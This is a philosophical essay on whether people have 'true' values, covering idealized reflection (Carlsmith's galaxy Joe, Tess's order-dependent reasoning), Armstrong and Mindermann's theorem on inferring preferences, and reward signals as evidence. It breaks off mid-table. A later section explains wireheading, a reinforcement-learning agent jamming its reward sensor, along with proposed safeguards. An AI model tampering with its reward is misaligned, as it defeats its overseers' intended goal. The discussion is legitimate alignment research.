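David Velleman raised a difficulty for such cases in a 1988 paper on Brandt. A person always takes in facts through some medium, such as words, pictures or diagrams. None of these media is neutral, and the same facts affect her desires differently in different media. A photograph of one sick girl might make Denny want to help her, while a table of deaths by region might make him want to send the money wherever it would save the most people. A recording of the piano might make him want to keep the money.

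More vivid reflection isn't always better either. Allan Gibbard imagined someone who would feel too disgusted to eat in company if he vividly pictured what happens inside people's digestive systems. This doesn't mean that eating with friends is bad for him.

The best reply to Velleman is to count only the desires Denny would have whichever medium we used to inform him. Denny might want to prevent some deaths from malaria whether he saw photographs, read a report or met a doctor, and that desire would count. But he might have no stable desire about how to divide the money between two villages. Giving this reply therefore means accepting that some questions about what Denny would ideally want have no answer.

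### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch asked in 2005 why a subjectivist should care about anyone's improved attitudes. If you want to know the time, you check that your watch's battery works, because the watch is supposed to match a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were simply whatever your watch showed, the battery wouldn't matter. A realist can say that a better-informed Ana would see more clearly what is good. But if Ana's attitudes make things good for her, it is unclear why the attitudes she would have if better informed should do this any better than her present ones.

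The subjectivist could say that actual desires give the wrong results, as when a man wants to drink the petrol in front of him. Enoch thought this shows that the theory needs idealization to match our opinions about what is good, but doesn't explain why a subjectivist in particular should accept idealization.

Sobel replied in 2009 that subjectivists have their own reason to appeal to informed attitudes. Roughly, a person's attitude should settle the value of an option only if it is an attitude to that option as it really is. The man wants gin, not petrol. At twenty, Ana may have been enthusiastic about surgery as she imagined it, so her enthusiasm is little evidence of whether real surgery is good for her. Information matters because it gives her an attitude to the real option, not because it brings her attitude into line with an independent value.

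Enoch rejected this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Sobel's reply does seem to justify giving people information about their options. It doesn't obviously justify making them calmer, more empathetic or more consistent, since a hot-tempered man may fully understand what he wants. Dale Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked how many roles idealization can play in a subjectivist theory. He thinks subjectivism itself requires us to idealize people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. If he is right, a subjectivist can't defend every kind of idealization by defending one.

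### Galaxy Joe

Even full information may change a person more than we expect. Carlsmith suspects that a fully informed version of himself would be more like a god than a person. To show how alien such a being might be, he imagines a "galaxy Joe" with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world full of light bouncing between tiny, mirror-like machines, which are computing something the real Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe tells him that it is a bit like happiness but probably isn't conscious, and warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake.

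Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the procedure that produced him. But Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become a stranger with odd tastes. Carlsmith compares Joe to a dog owner deciding whether to have Fido put down. We could imagine enlarging Fido's mind to the size of a galaxy, but few owners would think they ought to ask that mind what Fido truly values.

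The same doubt arises on a smaller scale. Suppose Joe, who thinks of himself as an altruist, learns that a novel turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. If he read it, he would say it had opened his eyes, but today he thinks of it as brainwashing. Or suppose people come out of a bliss-producing machine believing that nothing matters as much as bliss. They might have discovered how good bliss is, or they might have become addicted.

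One test is whether the influence would have worked whatever its content. If a speaker could persuade Joe of anything, we should distrust what Joe concludes after listening to him. But people love their home towns, and would have loved other towns if they had grown up there, and we don't usually call that brainwashing. The test may also miss some manipulative ideas that work because of what they say, as the novel does. Arbital accepts that the theory must separate valid arguments from those that "merely change our minds", and proposes using the standards the person would endorse. But the novel might also change Joe's standards.

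### Who chooses the procedure?

Carlsmith considers three ways of settling which idealization is the right one, and argues that none of them works.

We might try to choose the idealization procedure without consulting Joe's attitudes. Full information is the most plausible candidate, because it leaves him nothing more to learn about the world. But if he can't learn from any fact what to want for its own sake, as Hume thought, then knowing all the facts won't settle his conflicts. He will still have to weigh simple moral principles against his intuitions about particular cases. In science, we can prefer simple theories because they have often turned out to be true. That gives us no reason to prefer simple values if there is no independent truth for values to match. And if we add empathy or a calm mood to the procedure, we are assuming, for example, that calm people value better things than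 angry ones.

We could instead use Joe's present attitudes to settle how he should reflect. This appeals to subjectivists, but Joe may be as conflicted about how to reflect as he is about everything else. It also gives some of his attitudes power over the others. In Carlsmith's example, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. Both are desires, and it isn't clear why the second should remove the first. Frankfurt faced the same difficulty with Leo. Finally, Joe could no longer be wrong about how to reflect. Yet some people would happily choose a procedure that locked in their opinions before they had learned much, and we would want to say they were mistaken.

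That suggests using the procedure Joe would choose if he were ideal. But then we need to know what would make him ideal, so the definition is circular. We could accept any procedure that Joe would approve of after going through it, but far too many would pass. Someone who brainwashed him into maximizing paperclips could also make him grateful for it. We could have other copies of Joe check each step, but then more copies would have to check those copies. If ten copies thinking for a thousand years are good enough to define his values, it is hard to say why a hundred copies thinking for a million years wouldn't be better.

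A reader of the essay suggested improving Joe in small steps, with each new version of him choosing the next step. Carlsmith thought this was a reasonable way to decide whom to trust. It is especially sensible at the start, when Joe only needs more sleep and more time to think. But the reader agreed that it doesn't work as a definition of what is good, because even the early steps can favour one side of a conflict over another.

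### Two essays and an inheritance

The choice of procedure can matter even when the facts and arguments stay the same. In an invented case, Tess inherits £100,000 and wonders how much to give to strangers in need and how much to keep for her children. At first she thinks the strangers should get £50,000. She then reads two essays. One argues that she should give strangers everything, since they need it most, and the other that she should give them nothing, since parents owe what they have to their children.

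When Tess reads an essay, she moves halfway from her present view to its conclusion. But if the conclusion is more than £60,000 from her view, she finds it too far-fetched to take seriously and doesn't move.

1. Suppose she reads the essay about strangers first. Its conclusion is £50,000 away from her view, so she moves up to £75,000.
2. She then reads the essay about children. Its conclusion is now £75,000 away, so she ignores it.
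3. Each time she rereads both essays, she moves closer to £100,000, and the essay about children never affects her.
4. If she had read the essay about children first, she would have moved down to £25,000, ignored the essay about strangers, and ended up close to £0.

In both cases, Tess has read the same essays and knows the same facts, and further rereading won't change her mind. She will also approve of the order in which she read them. Whether she ends up giving away everything or nothing, she can say that the first essay showed her what was right before the second could mislead her.

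Someone might object that an ideal Tess would never dismiss an essay because its conclusion seemed far-fetched. The results do depend on how she responds.

| How Tess responds | Strangers first | Children first |
|---|---|---|
| Moves halfway, but ignores far-fetched conclusions | Approaches £100,000 | Approaches £0 |
| Always moves halfway | Never settles | Never settles |
| Averages the two conclusions after reading both | £50,000 | £50,000 |

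If she always moves halfway and keeps rereading the essays, she eventually swings between about £67,000 after the essay about strangers and about £33,000 after the other. Only averaging gives her a stable answer that doesn't depend on the order she reads them in.

If the essays were evidence about an independent fact, the order in which Tess read them shouldn't affect her conclusion. Under probability theory, a doctor who reads the results of two blood tests has made a mistake if her opinion depends on which she read first. We could demand the same consistency of Tess, but a subjectivist would have to explain why order should never matter when there is no fact for her to get right. Even then, we would have to choose between many rules that ignore order. For example, if Tess gave the essay about children twice as much weight as the other, she would settle on about £33,000.

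Real people's values often seem to depend on the order of events. Carlsmith describes someone who meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her and starts reading Seneca. In a reply to readers, he guesses that ideal reflection would depend a fair amount on its starting point, but says that how much is an empirical question. The experiments on choice blindness give his guess a little support, since giving reasons for an altered answer moved people further towards it. But those people were not fully informed and had only a few minutes to think.

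### If reflection converges, and if it doesn't

The best case for a subjectivist would be if every reasonable procedure, in every order, led Tess to £50,000. Nobody would then have to choose between procedures, and there would be a fact about what she would ideally want, which she could be ignorant of or wrong about.

Convergence would still leave some doubts. Carlsmith imagines an idea so captivating that it takes over every version of Joe on his way to full information. The versions would all agree, but we might suspect that something had gone wrong with them, and a subjectivist would find it hard to say what. Convergence also wouldn't show that subjectivism is true, because Tess's improved selves might agree only because they all recognised what was really good. And she might converge on £50,000 while her neighbour converged on nothing, which Lewis's theory allows but Smith's does not.

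It seems more likely that reflection would converge on some things and not on others. Every version of Tess in the table would think that burning the money is a mistake, although they disagree about how to divide it. We could then say that burning it would be a mistake by her standards, but that there is no fact about the ideal division. Carlsmith similarly doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he would be wrong to do that now.

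Yudkowsky suggests treating prohibitions differently from positive advice in such cases. If our distant future selves had an 80% chance of caring enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that would not be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it would probably be a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. In a related remark quoted in LessWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition*, he says he thinks that where reflection could lead to several different conclusions, an AI system should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them itself.

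We can still help someone who has no ideal preference. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three toppings at once and see which the person picks, or find out which they enjoy most. The person would certainly prefer a pizza that isn't poisonous, whatever the topping.

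If different reasonable procedures led Tess to completely different values, there would be no fact about what she would want after ideal reflection, only facts about what she would want after reading one essay first or responding to arguments in a particular way. She could still be wrong about how much good a charity does, or about what she wants today. But it would be a mistake to tell her that she had truly wanted a particular division all along.

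### Choosing without an ideal to copy

Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values, and can't just discover what an ideal self would choose. This would be true even if they had full information. Suppose Joe believes he should do whatever he would do if he knew everything, and then he learns everything. To find out what he should do, he asks what he would do now, and answers that he would try to do what he should. That returns him to the question of what he would do, and he can stop only by making a decision.

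Yudkowsky had said something similar in 2004. He thought it unlikely that a single theory would settle what people should care about, and expected that they would have to find the answer by deciding. He added that they can't do this if their only method is to consult their volitions.

Carlsmith also thinks a person may reject an ideal self even if all the procedures converge on it. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. In Carlsmith's view, the friend doesn't have to accept that self's values. He can treat his possible selves as advisors and decide how far to trust each one.

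The arguments against a single authoritative procedure are strong, but this last claim goes beyond them. If the friend rejects his Voldemort self because he cares about other people, his reflection should already have taken that concern into account. Either it gave the concern too little weight, so the procedure was a poor one, or he is refusing to follow his own reflection to the end. He is free to refuse, but a subjectivist who accepts the refusal has given up the idea that idealized values are the correct ones.

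It is also unclear how a person could be wrong about a value that he creates by choosing it. Carlsmith says that such a choice would in a sense be infallible, which brings back the problem that idealization was supposed to solve. He admits that he has no complete account of how the choice could be more than arbitrary. His best answer so far is that the chooser isn't indifferent, as someone picking between two identical tins in a shop would be. He accepts that some of these choices would be difficult to keep to and others impossible. At twenty, Ana might have chosen to become someone who loved operating, but her choice alone could not have made her look forward to it.

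## Can behaviour show what an agent really values?

Instead of asking what Ana would want after ideal reflection, we might be able to work out what she values by watching what she does in enough situations. Engineers try something similar with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers people's goals from their behaviour. They usually design these programs on the assumption that people act rationally apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the program has to infer both what a person wants and how she goes wrong in pursuing it.

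Behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both what an agent values and how rationally it pursues those values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this with a simple model in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

### Cake every afternoon

In the model, a person's policy, written π, is a complete account of what she would do in every situation. Her reward function, R, represents what she wants by giving each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes her intelligence, her habits and all her biases. An explanation of her behaviour is a pair (p, R) that satisfies

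p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we already know an agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. Watching the agent for longer therefore can't help us work out what it values.

Omar eats a slice of cake at work every afternoon. He may love cake, or he may want to lose weight but have little self-control. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. Omar could therefore want above all to rid the world of cake, if his planner makes him eat a slice every afternoon regardless of what he wants.

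Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" explanations, which anyone could construct mechanically from a record of what Omar does.

| Planner | Reward for eating cake | Reward for not eating it | Why Omar eats cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | He likes whatever he does |
| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | He dislikes whatever he does, and always does what he dislikes |
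| Indifferent: does the same thing whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | He wants nothing, and eats cake anyway |

The greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent accounts of Omar all fit everything Omar will ever do. On the greedy account, Omar never makes a mistake. On the anti-greedy account, Omar makes the worst possible mistake every time. On the indifferent account, no choice can be a mistake because Omar has no preferences.

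Anyone who wants to help Omar needs to know which explanation is right. Suppose a helper has to choose once between giving him cake and giving him fruit, and one of them is worth 1 to him and the other −1. If she chooses wrongly, her regret, which is the value he misses, is 2. If she tosses a coin, he gets 0 on average, so her expected regret is 1 whichever he prefers. She can't guarantee anything better. Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017. Whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function for which

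regret of her policy ≥ ½ × (largest regret of any policy under any reward function).

This bound describes only the worst case. Omar probably doesn't want to rid the world of cake. If we had good reason to think some reward functions unlikely, we could do better than chance.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

We might hope to find those grounds in Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although infinitely many rules would continue the series with 37. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

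By this measure, the explanations in the table are among the simplest that fit. Applying the planner in any of these explanations to its reward function reproduces Omar's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The indifferent explanation adds to that program a brief statement that he wants nothing. The greedy explanation adds an instruction to score whatever the program outputs as 1 and a rule to pick the highest score.

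Reversing an explanation also costs very little. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

A sensible explanation of Omar's behaviour might be that he enjoys cake but cares more about his health, and gives in when he smells baking. The reversed explanation is that he hates cake and wants even more to ruin his health, but is so bad at getting what he wants that he behaves exactly the same way. Written as formulas, the second explanation is only two minus signs longer than the first.

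Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar problems arise if we count a program's running time as well as its length. We could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three explanations in the table. But someone could get around this by combining them, for example by saying that Omar likes whatever he does at weekends and wants nothing on weekdays.

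The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. In a language designed for the purpose, the sensible explanation of Omar could be the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which short programs can do things like reverse a reward function or pick the highest number. "Reasonable" has no agreed definition, but this is a small weakness, because anyone designing a language to favour the sensible explanation would already have to know which explanation was sensible.

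A larger gap is that Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that it would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect the price of chocolate more than the price of wine. It would also depend on judgements that vary between people. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

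These are good reasons to think that a sensible explanation is complicated. But human behaviour is complicated too, and a model of people's wants and mistakes might still be the shortest way to reproduce it. Even then, the reversed explanation would be only two minus signs longer, and it would be reckless to rely on so small a difference when Omar's health is at stake.

The argument doesn't carry over to physics, even though physicists also split what they observe into two parts, the laws of nature and the starting conditions. Someone could propose a degenerate physics with no starting conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. But if two theories agree about everything that happens and everything that would have happened, a physicist can use either. Omar's helper can't do the same, because she needs to know R itself to decide whether to bring him more cake or hide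 it.

### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values from behaviour requires normative assumptions about what counts as a person's goal and what counts as a mistake. Suppose Omar tells his sister that he wants to give up cake, but later eats some. If we assume that people's calm statements are a better guide to their wants than what they do with cake in front of them, then he wants to give it up, and eating it is a mistake. If we assume instead that people usually get what they want when it is easy to get, then he wants the cake. Everything Omar does, including what he told his sister, is consistent with both assumptions.

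People constantly make assumptions like these about each other, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, since the theorem applies to human observers too. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, think a full list of these assumptions would be too complex to write by hand, and suggest that a program could learn from examples of them. One example is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is bad. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes.

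Nearly everyone would accept the example about anger, but Wentworth, who advises people to follow what they yearn for, might reject the one about moral values. In the true-self experiments, liberals and conservatives disagreed about which side of a conflicted man was real. Shared judgements therefore help most when there is little doubt about what someone wants, and least in cases like Ana's. Even if everyone agreed about Leo, they might only be agreeing that heroin is bad for him.

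Gorman and Armstrong also ran a simulation that shows how much can depend on such an assumption. A recommendation system chose one of 1,000 videos a day for each of 150 simulated viewers. Each video had five features related to viewers' preferences, such as its genre, and five that exploited their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a viewer would watch to the end was

e^(−(preference mismatch)² − (weakness mismatch)²).

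When a system with complete information about the viewers chose videos to keep them watching, they finished about 77% of the videos but ended up worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of about −2.4. When a system always chose the video closest to their preferences, they finished only about 46%, but their average score was about +3.

Preferences and weaknesses have the same effect in this formula. If we swapped the two labels, the viewers would finish the same videos and only their scores would change. The scores mean something only because Gorman and Armstrong decided in advance which five features were preferences.

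### Looking inside the agent

We could also study how an agent works. In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She matches his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards.

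If Alice were a computer program, we might be able to tell what she wants by reading the code. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and matches the bet if the chance is above a half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour, and matches the bet if the chance is below a half. But this works only if the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really represents that, and human brains have no such labels. When Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, he guessed that the answer would be no, unless we could also translate the model into beliefs, preferences and biases.

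In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong explains why it is hard to add the labels. Suppose we know that two parts of an agent feed into a third part that selects its actions. We might label the first two "beliefs" and "preferences", but the diagram would still fit if we swapped the labels. We could also draw the boundaries so that the part that selects actions contains nearly everything and "preferences" is only a wire leading into it, which would be the indifferent explanation again.

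Armstrong proposes to rule out such labellings with further assumptions, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that sudden changes in preferences accompany personal crises. He hopes that a few assumptions like these will be enough, but accepts that preferences, beliefs and biases may be too entangled to separate. One reader asked what would happen if no part of the agent corresponded to its preferences. Another, more optimistic, argued that a machine predicting people would probably find it useful to model their goals, just as knowing what each hockey team is trying to do makes it easy to predict what will change when the teams switch ends. Armstrong replied that it might, and that someone should test this.

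Looking inside is more helpful with Clippy. An engineer can change the scores in its utility slot and see that it behaves differently, so the explanation that Clippy is indifferent is false. If she instead found a list of costs and a procedure that picks the lowest, this wouldn't mean that Clippy hates paperclips, because its planning would still steer it towards them. The engineer still has to assume that an agent's values are what its planning steers it towards, but this is hardly controversial for a machine like Clippy.

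### Interpreting a stranger

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determined what he believed, wanted and meant by his words. He answered with a set of principles, including that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and that he should mostly believe and want what would be reasonable for someone with his history.

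These principles serve as normative assumptions, but Lewis thought they were part of our concepts of belief and desire. If he is right, an observer who says that Omar always does what he most dislikes has misunderstood what it means to dislike something. This is a good reply to the reversed and indifferent explanations, but it doesn't tell us whether Omar wants cake or wants to give it up, because the principles support both interpretations. A desire for cake gives him a good reason to eat it, but it is also reasonable to want to be healthy, and he told his sister that he wants this. Lewis was convinced that if two very different interpretations satisfied every principle perfectly, we must have missed a principle. He stated this as an article of faith and didn't argue for it.

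Donald Davidson also relied on charity, the principle that we should interpret people as mostly right and mostly consistent by our own standards. In one of his examples, a two-masted boat called a ketch sails past and your friend admires the "yawl", a slightly different kind of boat. If his eyesight is good, he probably uses the word differently from you, rather than having misjudged where the mast is. Davidson thought we had to be charitable, because if we couldn't make sense of most of what a creature did by our own standards, we would have no reason to think it had beliefs at all.

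Davidson's principle of charity could also mislead us about values, since the experiments on the true self suggest that people credit others with values they themselves approve of. The principle is safer for ordinary beliefs, such as a belief about where a boat's mast is, because the interpreter can check them by looking at the boat.

We take what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance towards something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he compares beliefs and desires to stripes in a picture made of black and white dots. If we can describe the picture more briefly as stripes with some dots out of place than by listing every dot, the stripes are really there, even if nobody has noticed them. Similarly, on his account, a desire is real if it is part of a pattern that lets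 us predict someone's behaviour much more efficiently than we could without it.

By this standard, the explanations in the table don't describe real wants. "Omar likes whatever he does" doesn't help us predict him, because we have to know what he will do before we can say what he likes. "Omar wants company" might do better, if it explained the cake, his lunches with colleagues and his dislike of working from home. But Dennett allowed that two people could find different patterns in the same behaviour, and that there might be no deeper fact about which was right. One friend might predict Ana fairly well from her ambition to be a surgeon, and another from her concern for her patients, with each treating different actions as exceptions.

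In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong objects that Dennett's purpose is to predict people, whereas we ask what people prefer in order to learn what would satisfy them. Armstrong imagines an AI system that could predict and manipulate people perfectly but still concluded that they were fully rational, and he says the system would not be wrong. In his view, people read each other's wants easily because evolution equipped them to do it, not because the wants are there for any observer to find.

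A reader called Veedrac replied that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is mistaken about the world. He compared preferences to temperature. Some things are hotter than others, but we can choose a scale on which hotter things get lower numbers, as Anders Celsius did when he set water's boiling point at 0 and its freezing point at 100. On this view, the reversed explanation only turns the scale upside down. Armstrong answered that people have preferences only in a subjective sense, which they can partly define through empathy and reflection.

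Veedrac seems right about agony. Someone who knew what agony felt like would have evidence about his preference beyond his behaviour. But cake and fruit differ much less clearly in how they feel, and Omar's feelings about them may conflict.

### Is there anything left for "true" to add?

In *Values Are Facts*, the economist Robin Hanson describes three kinds of fact that people might mean by someone's values. The first concerns the goals that best fit the person's actions, including actions they would take in other circumstances. The second concerns what fits their attitudes towards actions, such as approval. The third concerns the norms of their community. For example, Omar eats cake, disapproves of eating it, and works in an office where people expect him to join in. If someone says she means Omar's "true real values" instead, and can't connect them to any of these facts, Hanson is not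 sure what she could mean.

One of Hanson's readers objected that he was confusing facts about which values people have with facts about what is really valuable. Ana's aunt, for instance, could say that she means the second kind. This is a fair reply about correct values, but it doesn't answer Hanson's doubt about actual ones. The theorem raises a different difficulty for him, because we have to assume something about how rational Omar is before we can find the goals that best fit his actions. Even facts about which goals fit best therefore depend partly on the framework we choose.

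The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner is sceptical for a similar reason in his series *Reducing Goodhart*. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks what you want tends to stop doing so once you try hard to maximize it. Steiner thinks a person has no single function of true values to compare with a machine's learned goal, although people often apply the law to AI by imagining a gap between the two. Anyone who tries to extract such a function has to make choices, such as what to do when the person says different things at different times. In the last post, *Goodhart*, he challenges people still looking for true values to explain how their favourite method models human beings, and then to compare it with reasonable alternatives.

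*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that one function could represent everything a person values. Some of those values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Ana's manual work and her evenings at home could be incommensurable for her.

Steiner's choices show that a person's values are hard to infer, but values can exist even if they are hard to infer. His stronger point is that when reasonable methods disagree, nothing further seems to make one of them right. This would still leave some facts about whether a helper was serving Omar well. A helper who poisoned the cake would be failing him on every reasonable interpretation, while one who hid it would be helping him on some and hindering him on others.

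### What a claim about true values should predict

Suppose Omar's sister says that he truly wants to give up cake. If nothing he did or felt could count against this, she would be telling us nothing about him. Her claim is testable only if she says what she expects him to do or feel, and how that differs from what his colleagues expect.

| What Omar truly wants | The canteen moves the cake to an empty room | On Sunday, he can cancel his cake for the week | He goes a month without cake |
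|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | He goes to the cake | He keeps it | He misses it |
| Company | He stays with his colleagues | He doesn't much mind | He is content if he still has company |
| To give up cake | He avoids the room, unless he smells baking | He cancels it | He is glad |

The first two tests concern choices in new conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed we know the whole policy, which left nothing to predict. Real observers know only part of it, so a claim that correctly predicts the rest has an advantage over one that just records what Omar has already done. The reversed explanation would still make the same predictions, so we also need to assume that people generally pursue what they value. We should choose our other assumptions before we see the results, because otherwise his sister could always blame a wrong prediction on a new weakness.

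The month without cake tests whether Omar later regrets or endorses the change. This is informative only if the rival claims predict different reactions. As Dora's case showed, later approval does not always show what someone wanted before. People also sometimes defend answers they never gave, so Omar would do better to keep a diary during the month than to explain his feelings at the end.

Independent methods should also agree. Scientists trust temperature measurements partly because different kinds of thermometers give matching results. Omar's sister could compare his choices on Sundays with his diary and with the guesses of friends who haven't heard her theory. A record of the reward signals in his brain might be a further check. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share an assumption. If Omar and his friends think that cake is bad for people, they might all conclude that deep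 down he wants to stop eating it.

Suppose Omar cancels the cake every Sunday but is miserable for the whole month. His sister could say that he chooses to give up cake when he plans ahead, and his colleagues could say that he is happier eating it. Both would be right, but unless some further test favoured one of these claims, neither side could say that theirs showed what he truly wanted.

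## Are reward signals evidence about an agent's values?

Omar cancelled his cake every Sunday and was miserable without it. To find out what he values, we might look at the reward signals in his brain, which reinforce whatever he was doing or thinking just before them. Good cake usually produces a positive signal, and a burnt tongue a negative one. In 2024, the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed that people already use these signals as evidence of what they value, much as they use their eyes to find out what is in a room.

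Wentworth and Lorell start from the way people talk about having been wrong about what they wanted. Someone who says that an ambition she pursued for years now looks like a social script is correcting a belief about her values, not just reporting a change in her urges. Wentworth and Lorell take this as strong evidence that something in people's heads works like a belief about values. They may be right, but it doesn't follow that the beliefs are about anything, since people also form beliefs about their destiny, which may not exist.

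If Hume is right that no fact about the outside world implies what an agent should value, it is unclear where evidence about values could come from. The proposal's answer is that a reward signal could be such evidence because it is a fact about the agent. But it is evidence only of what she actually values, not of what she should value.

### Eating ant larvae

Wentworth and Lorell's main example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. A diner tries it, enjoys it and concludes that she values it. Then someone tells her that she is eating ant larvae. She pictures them squirming, feels disgusted and lowers her estimate of how much she values the dish. Someone else tells her that escamoles are very healthy. She already believes that she values health, so if she trusts him she raises the estimate again, even though the news produces no reward signal. Finally, she reflects that she has an automatic aversion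 to putting insects in her mouth. Her disgust may come from that aversion rather than from her values, so she reverses part of the reduction.

Statisticians call this last step explaining away. A wet lawn is evidence of rain, but much weaker evidence once you learn that the sprinkler was on. Suppose that before she feels any disgust, the diner thinks there is a 0.3 probability that she really disvalues eating insects. She expects to feel disgust with probability 0.9 if she does and 0.1 if she doesn't. When she feels it, her probability rises to

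(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

She then learns that she has a reflex that produces disgust at insects with probability 0.9, whatever she values. Her probability becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.3.

This is the same as her prior probability, because she was equally likely to feel disgust whether or not she disvalued eating insects. If the reflex is slightly weaker, her disgust is still some evidence. For example, if the probability of disgust is 0.95 when she disvalues eating insects and 0.8 when she doesn't, her probability that she disvalues it rises to about 0.34.

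The calculation assumes that the reflex is separate from her values. She could get some evidence about the reflex by biting into chocolate shaped like a larva. If she gags, the reflex responds to appearance alone. But on a pleasure-based theory of desire, a disposition to feel disgust at eating insects is part of being averse to eating them, so she can't explain the disgust away. Wentworth and Lorell assume that her values cause her feelings, as rain causes the wet lawn.

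### An agent that learns its goal from rewards

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) had already described an idealized agent that works this way. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent tries to get as much reward as it can. If winning at chess gives it 1 and losing gives it −1, and it is clever enough, it would stop playing and tamper with its sensor so that it always reads 1. Researchers call this wireheading. Everitt and Hutter compare such an agent to someone who would enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which supplies the most pleasant delusions.

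Their alternative is an agent that cares about the state of the world and uses reward to learn which states are good. In their model,

observed reward = d(u*(s)),

where *s* is the state of the world, u* is the true utility function, which the agent doesn't know, and *d* is whatever happens to the signal on its way to the agent. If the sensor works, *d* changes nothing. If the agent has jammed the sensor at 1, *d* turns every value into 1.

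Treating reward as evidence doesn't by itself prevent cheating. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 2/3 probability that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 probability that it is worth 1, while a neutral position is worth 0 in either case. If it loses and jams the sensor, it will see a reward of 1, conclude that losing was the goal, and count the result as a success. A surgeon would make a similar mistake if she took a euphoric drug before every operation and concluded that she loved operating.

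Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent to actions for which its predicted chance of seeing each reward matches the chance, given its beliefs about its utility function, that the outcome is worth that much. This rules out losing with a jammed sensor, because the agent is certain to see a reward of 1 but believes there is only a 1/3 chance that losing is worth 1. Under this restriction, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn about its utility function from the rewards it gets, just as you can learn whether there is milk in the fridge by looking, even though deciding to look shouldn't change your opinion.

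In a small simulation with ten possible utility functions, the ordinary agent always chose a state with a jammed sensor. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states where the sensor was accurate. But it first needed two states where the signal was certain to be accurate, to work out how probable each utility function was. The test can also miss a sensor that reverses rewards, because if the agent thinks 1 and −1 are equally likely, reversing them leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, later described a different safeguard, in which an agent judges its plans by its current reward function.

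In the chess example, there is a fact for the agent to learn because the rewards come from a judge who has the true utility function, but Ana's brain contains no such judge.

### When do the signals add up to values?

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* gives an account of what would make a claim about Ana's values true. There is no squirgle behind the television screen, but the pictures are much easier to describe as many views of one object than one by one. Wentworth and Lorell think values exist in the same sense, so a person has actual values exactly to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly describes her reward signals.

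Imagine a record of 1,000 moments in Ana's training, each marked as rewarding or unrewarding. Listing them one by one takes 1,000 binary digits. Suppose it takes 100 digits to write down a valuation, such as "likes talking to patients, dislikes operating". If the valuation is wrong about a fraction *e* of the moments, correcting it takes about

1,000 × (−*e* log₂*e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*))

more digits. With 5% errors that is 286, so the whole record fits into 386. Using one valuation before some date and another after it costs a further 100 digits, plus about 10 for the date.

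| Ana's record | Digits with one valuation | Digits with two | What it suggests |
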